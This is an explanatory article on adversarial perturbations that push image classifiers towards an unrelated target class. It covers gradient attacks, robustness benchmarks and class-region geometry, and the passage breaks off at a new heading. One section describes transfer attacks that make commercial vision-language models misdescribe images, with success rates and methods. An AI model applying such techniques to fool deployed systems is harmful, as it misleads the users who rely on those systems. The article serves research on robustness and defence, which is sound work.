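# Adversarial perturbations towards an unrelated class: what the target class reveals about what a network has learned

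## How can invisible noise make a classifier answer “sports car”?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that take an image and score each class on a fixed list. Given a photograph of a dog, a classifier might score "dog" highest. The right pattern of pixel changes, each too slight for a person to notice, can make "sports car" score highest instead.

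Researchers have studied the effect since 2013, mostly as a security problem, but it is also relevant to what networks learn. A network that can tell sports cars from dogs in ordinary photographs has learned something about sports cars. The perturbation may contain some of what the network learned, in a form people can't see, or it may exploit a quirk of one network that has nothing to do with cars. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how an attacker finds the perturbation.

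### Pixels, scores and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. The smallest change such a file can record is therefore 1/255, which is one level of brightness in one colour of one pixel.

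The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "sports car" is 5 below the logit for "dog", the ratio of the sports car probability to the dog probability is $e^{-5}$, about 1 to 148, and the log-odds of sports car against dog are −5.

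Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce a loss that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how steeply the loss would rise with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker also computes a gradient, but keeps the weights fixed and computes it with respect to the input. This gradient has 150,528 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry shows whether the loss would rise or fall as that value increases, and how steeply. One backward pass through the network computes them all.

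In the running example, "dog" is the source class (the image's true class) and "sports car" is the target class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the target class. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success.

The attacker also has to keep the size of the perturbation within a budget ε (epsilon). The most common measure of size, or norm, here is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 levels in either direction. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it permits a big change in a few places if the rest barely move. Neither norm measures exactly what people can see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the $L_\infty$ norm as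 a stand-in for visual similarity and noted that the field needed something more comprehensive. "Invisible" is shorthand for "within a small budget", and budgets vary a good deal between experiments.

### The discovery

The first systematic report came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, so one would expect a network that does well on new photographs to be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of each. They tested this by searching for the nearest failure. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and any label $l$ they cared to choose, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces the label:

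$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values in the legal range, so that the result is still an image. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum, $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$. The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises outputs far from the label $l$. They then searched for a value of the trade-off $c$ at which the network gave $x+r$ the label $l$.

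Szegedy and colleagues could cause a misclassification with every image they tried, in every network they studied. Their best-known demonstration used AlexNet, then a leading network on the ImageNet collection of photographs. AlexNet classified all of the original pictures correctly, but classified every perturbed version as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers picked the pictures at random and did not select among them afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per value, was 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. They had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible.

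Szegedy and colleagues tested whether random noise could cause the same errors on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, adversarial perturbations with an average size of about 0.065 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. At a standard deviation of 1, when a person could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. The adversarial perturbations cause errors because of their direction, and random sampling almost never finds a damaging direction. The researchers pictured the failures as low-probability "pockets" near practically every image.

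The experimenters also tested transfer, the success of a perturbation against a network it was not made for. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network with the same architecture on each half, and gave each network the perturbed images made for the other. At their original size, about 0.06, perturbations made for the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of that size. When the experimenters enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, the error reached 43%, against 2.7% for random noise.

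So the pockets are not entirely an accident of one training run. But much about them could still be accidental, since most of the unstretched perturbations failed to transfer. The experiment also counted every error as a success and did not record whether the second network gave the same wrong answer as the first.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, then adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top\eta$. When no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the score increases most if $\varepsilon$ is added to every input with a positive weight and subtracted from every input with a negative weight, so $\eta =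 \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score then grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For a given $\varepsilon$ and $m$, the score can therefore change more in an image with more pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the sports-car-minus-dog score is a linear function of the image's 150,528 values, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. These weights are invented, and no real network has weights this uniform in size. The dog photograph starts at log-odds of −5, and each value may change by 1/255, which is a single level.

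- If every change has the sign of its weight, each contributes 0.02/255, or about 0.000078, and all the contributions point the same way. Together they come to 150,528 × 0.000078 ≈ 11.8.
- If the signs are random, most contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388, and 388 × 0.000078 ≈ 0.03.

The aligned perturbation therefore raises the log-odds from −5 to +6.8. If dog and sports car are the only serious candidates, the probability of "sports car" goes from 0.7% to 99.9%. The random perturbation changes each pixel's brightness by just as much, but leaves the log-odds at −5 to within a few hundredths. Random noise would have to be about 160 times larger, or about two-thirds of the full brightness range at every pixel, to shift the log-odds by 5 in a typical draw, and half of the draws would shift them away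 from "sports car". Aligned changes to only about 42% of the values are enough for even odds.

Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear score responds to any pattern that aligns with its weights, even when everything else in the image is far stronger.

For a real network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in place of the weights. It computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the signs, and changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label. In the demonstration on GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after that network's conversion to real numbers. The resulting picture, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is probably the most reproduced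 in the field. It shows a panda that the network classifies as a "gibbon" after the perturbation. The attack was untargeted, so it only pushed the image away from "panda" and did not aim for "gibbon".

The success of such a crude method is some evidence for the linear account, but there is also direct evidence against its literal form. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the network computes a single linear function within each. If the account held exactly, an image and its perturbed version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The network's response is therefore not linear all the way from dog to sports car. Small changes across the image can still add up to a large effect,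 because the gradient only needs to keep pointing roughly the right way along the path, not to stay constant. But an attacker who follows the first gradient for the whole distance will waste some of the perturbation budget.

### Aiming at a chosen class

The modern form of the targeted attack turns Szegedy's problem around. The attacker no longer asks for the smallest perturbation that produces the label, and instead fixes the budget and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within it that makes the target class $t$ most probable:

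$$\text{minimise } L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ are the network's weights, which the attacker doesn't change. The attacker treats "sports car" as the correct label for the dog photograph and adjusts the photograph to reduce the loss, whereas training would adjust the weights.

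The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-\nabla z_t + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$, where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ is its probability, and $t$ is the target class, "sports car". When nearly all the remaining probability belongs to "dog", this reduces to $(1-p_t)(\nabla z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla z_{\text{car}})$. Descending this gradient raises the sports-car logit and lowers the dog logit, which increases the same difference score as in the linear example. A targeted perturbation therefore acts partly against the source class, so anyone looking for a sports car in it should expect to find some removal of dog as well.

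The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as the benchmark attack. They wrote it for the untargeted case. For a chosen target the step from image $x^k$ to image $x^{k+1}$ is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, t)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, the operation that pulls the result back inside the budget. Take a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2 levels. One step then goes as follows:

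- The attacker runs the current image through the network, computes the loss for "sports car", and runs backward to get the gradient for every pixel value.
- Suppose that one value was 120 in the original photograph and that earlier steps have brought it to 127. Its gradient is negative, meaning that a higher value would lower the loss. The step raises it to 129.
- The budget allows only 112 to 128, so the projection sets the value to 128.
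- A neighbouring value also stands at 127 after starting at 120, but its gradient is positive. The step lowers it to 125, which is inside the budget, and the projection leaves it there.
- A nearly black value that started at 3 may rise as far as 11 but can fall only to 0, because an image has no negative brightness.

The cycle then repeats from the new image, with a new gradient. Repetition handles the curvature that makes the one-step method inaccurate, because each gradient only has to be accurate for a change of two levels. For an $L_2$ budget, the projection instead scales down the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

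Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget for each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, the final losses were nearly the same, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. These runs were untargeted, so the result carries over to targeted ones only by analogy. If it does carry over, a dog photograph has a great many sports-car perturbations that are about equally effective but barely resemble one another, and what an observer sees in one of them may depend on where the search began.

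### Training against the attack

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set with their true labels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with a one-step method that produces perturbations quickly enough to use throughout training. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the images they attacked, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. When they instead trained a network on images with random changes of the same size at each pixel, its error under attack was still 86.2%. Random noise is ineffective both as an attack and as training data because, on average, it has no component in the direction of the adversarial perturbation.

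A one-step attack is a weak sparring partner, though, and Mądry and colleagues replaced it with PGD. They stated the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the worst perturbation within the budget for each training image $x$ with true label $y$. The outer part chooses weights that keep the average loss on these perturbed images low. A network trained successfully this way is robust, but only for the stated budget and norm.

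The usual score for such networks is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so the published figures come from a fixed set of strong attacks and are upper limits that a better attack could lower (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). The best CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group reached 46% in 2017.

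### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Defences have improved slowly since then. The standard test is still CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank defended networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 networks listed there. The most robust has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unperturbed images, so the defence lowers accuracy by about six points even without an attack.

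Out of a hundred test images, this network misclassifies about six without any attack, an attacker can make it misclassify about eighteen more, and it still classifies about seventy-five correctly. The test is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker. Moving an image to one particular class is harder, so fewer than eighteen would go to any class the attacker chose in advance. Salvatore and colleagues measured an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

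*MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), holds the record. They took an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and modified it to replace any internal value within a set distance of its average with the average itself. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use them. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, came close with a different architecture, reaching 74.97% robust and 95.76% ordinary accuracy.

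The ceiling against which to judge 75% may be near 90% rather than 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data, and they predict by extrapolation that it levels off near 90%. They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because some of those images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, but it suggests that at 8/255, on pictures only 32 pixels across, an attack sometimes changes what is in the picture, so some successful attacks may not be errors by the network. Most of the gap between 75% and 90% remains, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust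 as human vision, which they connect with the size of a network's perceptual manifolds, the sets of all inputs that it assigns to a class with high confidence.

Unlike small benchmark networks, the large commercial vision-language models that people now use take an image together with text and answer in free prose. They have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker's target is a picture or a description. Their makers don't release the weights, so the attacker can't compute a gradient and has to rely on transfer from open models.

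Perturbing an image towards an unrelated target still works against commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 unrelated target photographs. Using five open models, they adjusted each source photograph until its internal representation in those models was close to that of its target. They then asked commercial models to describe the result. In August 2026 the attack succeeded in an average of 66.7% of cases across five commercial models, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, with Claude-Opus-5 at 75.6%. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can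 We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the attacked model while building the perturbation. They used an open model's answers to find which parts of an image most affect its description, and concentrated the perturbation there.

These rates depend partly on a generous noise limit and a loose criterion of success. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, which is twice the CIFAR-10 limit and about 6% of the brightness range, so "invisible" is only loosely accurate. To judge success, another language model compares descriptions of the perturbed and target photographs. A similarity of 0.5 counts, which roughly means that the two share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.9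 to a related attack on models from the same three companies, and success fell to between 3.3% and 15%. So an attacker can often get a commercial model to describe a dog as a sports car, but seldom as a particular sports car in a particular street. The looser threshold is more relevant to whether the class has changed.

Targeted transfer of this kind is a stricter test than the 2013 MNIST experiment, because the second model has to give the attacker's chosen answer rather than any wrong one. A quirk of one open model would be unlikely to produce that result in systems from three different companies, so the perturbation must be acting on something the models have in common. That could be a real regularity in how sports cars look, or a quirk the models share because their makers trained them in similar ways on similar pictures.

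## Can any class be the target, and what decides where an image ends up?

An attacker who makes a network classify a dog photograph as a sports car chose that class in advance. With a different class in the loss, the attack would have made the network classify the same photograph as an ostrich or a teapot. The label "sports car" alone is therefore no evidence that the network connects dogs with sports cars, or that this particular dog has anything in common with one.

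Evidence about what a network has learned has to come from things the attacker doesn't choose, such as the size of the perturbation each target needs. In an untargeted attack, the attacker doesn't choose the final class either, so that class depends on the network. The same is true of a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the prediction on many images.

An attacker can choose almost any class as the target. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), perturbations built with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reached each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with an average success rate above 90%. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of source and target class in their experiments and found none that was practically unreachable.

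### The nearest boundary

The usual way to ask which class an image is closest to is DeepFool, an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a geometric picture. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a classifier divides this space into one region per class. If the scores are linear functions of the image, the "dog" region is a polyhedron, and each of its flat faces is the boundary with another class. The distance from the photograph to the boundary with class $k$ is

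$$\frac{|z_k - z_{\text{dog}}|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_{\text{dog}}\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the dog logit and the logit of class $k$, and the denominator is how fast that gap closes per unit of distance. DeepFool computes this ratio for every other class, picks the class with the smallest value, and moves the image straight toward the corresponding face.

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network labels a photograph "dog" and scores "wolf" second, 3 points behind. If that gap shrinks by 2 points per unit of perturbation, the boundary with "wolf" is 1.5 units away. "Sports car" is 8 points behind, but its gap shrinks by 10 points per unit, so its boundary is only 0.8 units away. The smallest perturbation that changes the label therefore changes it to "sports car".

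In a real network the boundaries curve. DeepFool therefore works out the polyhedron around the current image, steps to its nearest face, and repeats from there until the label changes. It also lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and can miss the smallest possible perturbation, but it comes much closer than the fast gradient sign method. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

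Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, modified DeepFool to target a chosen class. The original method changed the label of a goose photograph to "albatross" with a change of 0.23% to the image, and the new one changed it to "mongoose" with a change of 1.57%. The sevenfold difference isn't a fair measure of how much farther away mongoose is, because the original attack stopped just over the boundary, with albatross at 48.57% and goose at 48.51%, while the targeted attack continued until mongoose reached 95.10%.

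### What a chosen target costs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same standard for targeted and untargeted attacks. They trained classifiers on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures grouped according to which program made them. They used the same images at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across. For the most robust classifier at each size, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to move 90% of the images.

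At 400 pixels, reaching a chosen target class took on average 2.3 times as much change as an untargeted attack for seeds, 2.6 times for food and 3.9 times for generated pictures. The hardest target in each collection took 3.2, 4.4 and 6.5 times as much, respectively. These ratios compare squared lengths, so the perturbations were about 1.5 to 2 times as long for the average target, and at most about 2.5 times as long for the hardest. At 64 pixels, the average ratio was between 3.5 and 3.8 for all three collections. It fell with image size for seeds and food, but not steadily for the generated pictures.

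The researchers also proved a theorem that would explain why targeting is so cheap. Take the cube of all possible images and suppose that every class region fills at least some fixed share $V_0$ of it. In a space with very many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any region of reasonable size, and aiming at one particular region adds a distance of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

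For a class with a thousandth of the volume, the extra distance is about 1.5, which is the length of a one-level change to every value in a 224 by 224 photograph. The extra distance doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but the length of a perturbation with a given average change per pixel does. So as images get larger, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen target shrinks towards zero relative to the length of such a perturbation.

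The theorem is informative only if the images of a class are spread fairly evenly through the cube, and real images seem not to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the images of each class fit into a box whose volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. With realistic numbers, the bound of this type for untargeted attacks is uninformative. Experiments show that small perturbations can reach a chosen target class, but there is no agreed explanation, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the way neural networks are built.

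### Similar classes as targets

Researchers often take for granted that similar classes are easier targets. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, state that changing "cat" to "aeroplane" is harder than changing it to "dog". The tests in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) rely on the same assumption. They use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings, and treat the most similar class as the attacker's best case and the least similar as the worst.

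The measurements mostly agree, but the effect is uneven. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) reports attacks that change a single pixel. On one network, these attacks often moved images of class 5 to class 3 but hardly ever to class 8. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, those classes would be dog, cat and ship. Some classes were also hard to reach from any other class, and these differed between networks, which similarity can't explain. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) counts the queries to the network that an attack needs for each pair of classes. Deer images were the easiest to attack, and cars and trucks the hardest. The researchers conjecture that similar labels make an attack more effective, but had no good measure of similarity to test this.

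Jia and colleagues, who attacked commercial models using pairs of unrelated photographs, used CLIP to score the similarity of each source and target photograph, then compared successful attacks with failed ones. The successful pairs were more similar on all 12 models they examined. The differences were small, and since the researchers sorted the pairs after the attack, the result doesn't establish that similarity caused the success.

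The effect of similarity between classes is clearest when the attacker doesn't name a target. On ImageNet, many adversarial examples land in a class close to the original, such as one brown dog breed for another (*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). ImageNet makes this more likely because many of its 1,000 classes closely resemble one another (*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, 2021). A targeted attack can also land in a class near the target instead of the target itself. The CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* made the target the top answer in 67% of ImageNet cases, but put it among the top five in 95%.

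When an untargeted attack changes a network's label for a picture of a dog, one would expect the new label to be another breed. If the new label were "sports car", that would need some explanation.

### Dominant labels

Universal perturbations produce unexpected labels. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built them without specifying a target class. They went through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, added it to the perturbation, and projected the sum back within the size limit.

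A single pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks it was made for. The perturbation's direction again matters far more than its size. On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same $L_2$ length changed 10%.

The researchers then drew a graph for GoogLeNet, with an arrow from one class to another if most images of the first were reclassified as the second. The graph consisted of separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all the arrows led to one label. They called these labels dominant and hypothesized that they occupy large regions of image space, so an image pushed out of its own region is likely to land in one of them.

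They didn't test this, and another of their results allows a different explanation. They found the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many photographs, and most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random pattern made from 100 of those directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate of ordinary noise. A label might therefore dominate because its boundary lies in the same direction from many different photographs, even if the region behind the boundary isn't especially large. The pattern might also contain something typical of the dominant class.

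*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also reports dominant labels on VOC2012, a smaller image collection, but most flips there were between related categories, such as cat and dog. Similarity and dominance evidently both play a part, and how much each matters depends on the network and the list of classes.

### The size of a class region

The question of whether class regions are large goes back to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they generated images that people found unrecognisable but that networks assigned to a class with great confidence, at least 99.6% in the examples reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). These "fooling images" have no source photograph and no perturbation budget. They show that the set of images a network classifies as "sports car" contains much more than sports cars and slightly altered photographs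 of other things.

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much more. They measured the perceptual manifold of each class $c$, counting a probability above a threshold $p_0$, usually 0.9, as high confidence:

$$\text{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c\mid x) > p_0\}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Drawing a sample from the manifold starts with an image of pure noise, with each value random between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the class's probability until it passes the threshold. This is close to PGD, except that no perturbation budget keeps the result close to a starting photograph.

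They estimate the dimension of the manifold from up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio (PR) uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 3. If one of the three directions has ten times the variance of each of the other two, the ratio drops to 1.4.

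The two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a space of dimension $d$, half of these ratios should be below $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. Unlike the participation ratio, 2NN can follow a curved surface. But the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. The 2NN figures for networks are therefore lower bounds.

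| Network | Pixel values | PR, network's class | PR, photographs | 2NN, network's class | 2NN, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP with small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP with full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

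CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers define the manifold as all images whose CLIP similarity to a piece of text is at least 0.6. This threshold is high, since real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent from noise nevertheless reached 0.6, and the resulting images still looked like noise to a person.

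As a control, the researchers used the nonsense text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its manifold was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", to within statistical error. The text describes nothing, so CLIP can't have learned what it looks like. An attacker can therefore reach a class even if the network has learned nothing about it, and a large manifold isn't a sign that the network has learned the class.

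Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the dimension figures need careful reading, because every sample starts as noise, which already varies in every direction. A million images of untouched noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the network's 3,060. The network's figure mainly shows that gradient ascent hardly had to change the noise before the network became confident. This is remarkable, but it reflects how close the noise was to images the network classifies confidently at least as much as it reflects the dimension of the set of those images.

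The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, not all the images that a person would call a dog. People still recognise a dog under faint noise, which can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of all images that a person would call a dog may therefore also have full dimension in the strict mathematical sense.

### Why a large region is close to every image

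A manifold that spreads in nearly every direction should be close to any image, and Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to work out how close. They replace the class region with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has $d$ dimensions and sits at a random place in the $D$-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

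$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's average radius (the root mean square of its half-widths). The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the square of their difference averages 1/6. In the remaining directions the ellipsoid extends towards the image, and only the part of the distance beyond its edge counts, which gives the second term.

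With 3,072 pixel values, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The researchers chose the radii so that a full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the estimated volume of a standard network's manifold. In their simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for the lowest-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for the highest-dimensional ones, compared with 512 between two random images.

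But a squared distance of 50 is still far more than an attacker is allowed. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the most allowed, gives a squared distance of about 3, so the ellipsoid is about four times as far away as the longest allowed perturbation. The manifolds of real undefended networks are closer than the model predicts, since the attack on the standard network succeeds every time. The model gives a reason why more dimensions should mean less distance, but it doesn't explain why such small perturbations work.

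### Eighteen networks

If large manifolds make networks fragile, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Both estimates of the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the 2NN estimate about 150, far below the standard network's figures but still many times those for photographs.

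They also measured the distance from each noise image to the manifold. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for the highest. They repeated the measurement for the class "truck", starting from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and varied from network to network in the same way, so the result isn't specific to noise. A smaller comparison of ImageNet networks gave the same trends.

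The samples also became recognisable, but only in the most robust networks and only for those networks' classes of lowest dimension. All samples look like noise for the standard network and for a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose lowest participation ratio for any class is 1,397. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, the samples for dog and horse become recognisable, at participation ratios of about 300. In a network with 71%, a person can recognise a horse, a dog and a deer, at participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. On ImageNet, the samples from robust networks begin to show textures and parts of objects.

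The 2NN figures are lower bounds, so they can't rank the networks with certainty. The estimates were still rising at a million samples, and one network's true dimension could be further above its estimate than another's. But the networks kept the same order at every sample size, and the participation ratios, which had levelled off by a million samples on CIFAR-10, match that order.

### From correlation to cause

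Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until their manifolds shrink. The correlation across 18 networks fits this, but it also fits the reverse, that making a network robust shrinks its manifolds. The robust networks in the comparison mostly owe their robustness to adversarial training, which pushes class boundaries away from the training images, and smaller manifolds could be a by-product. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because none of the networks had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional manifolds. Separating them would require shrinking the manifolds without adversarial training and then testing whether the networks become robust.

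The method itself probably strengthens the correlation in two ways. First, the distance and the dimension come from the same runs of gradient ascent. Noise images that barely move keep the dimension of noise, while images that move far have more opportunity to become alike, so the two measurements are partly linked by construction. Second, the threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary test images, but robust ones are often only 60% to 70% confident, even when they are right. A robust network's manifold therefore contains only images that it classifies with unusual confidence, which is probably a smaller set. An attack can succeed with much less than 90% confidence, because it only has to make the target the top class.

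Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests the opposite. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of class regions without sampling from noise. They took a training image of another class and let gradient descent change it only along a set number of random directions. The fewer directions gradient descent needs to reach the target class with 50% probability, the higher the dimension of the class region. In their experiments, networks with more training data or wider layers had class regions of higher dimension, and networks with such regions were more resistant to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption.

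These weren't adversarial attacks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. High dimension may go with good performance among ordinary networks, and with fragility when ordinary networks are compared with adversarially trained ones. If so, dimension alone can't make a network fragile, and where the regions lie, or how close they come to real photographs, must also matter.

The two studies agree that any class can be the target. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, Fort and colleagues found that every class region had more than 3,000 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. An attacker who can make changes of any size therefore typically needs only about 70 randomly chosen directions in pixel space to reach any of the ten classes.

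## Does the perturbation look like the target class?

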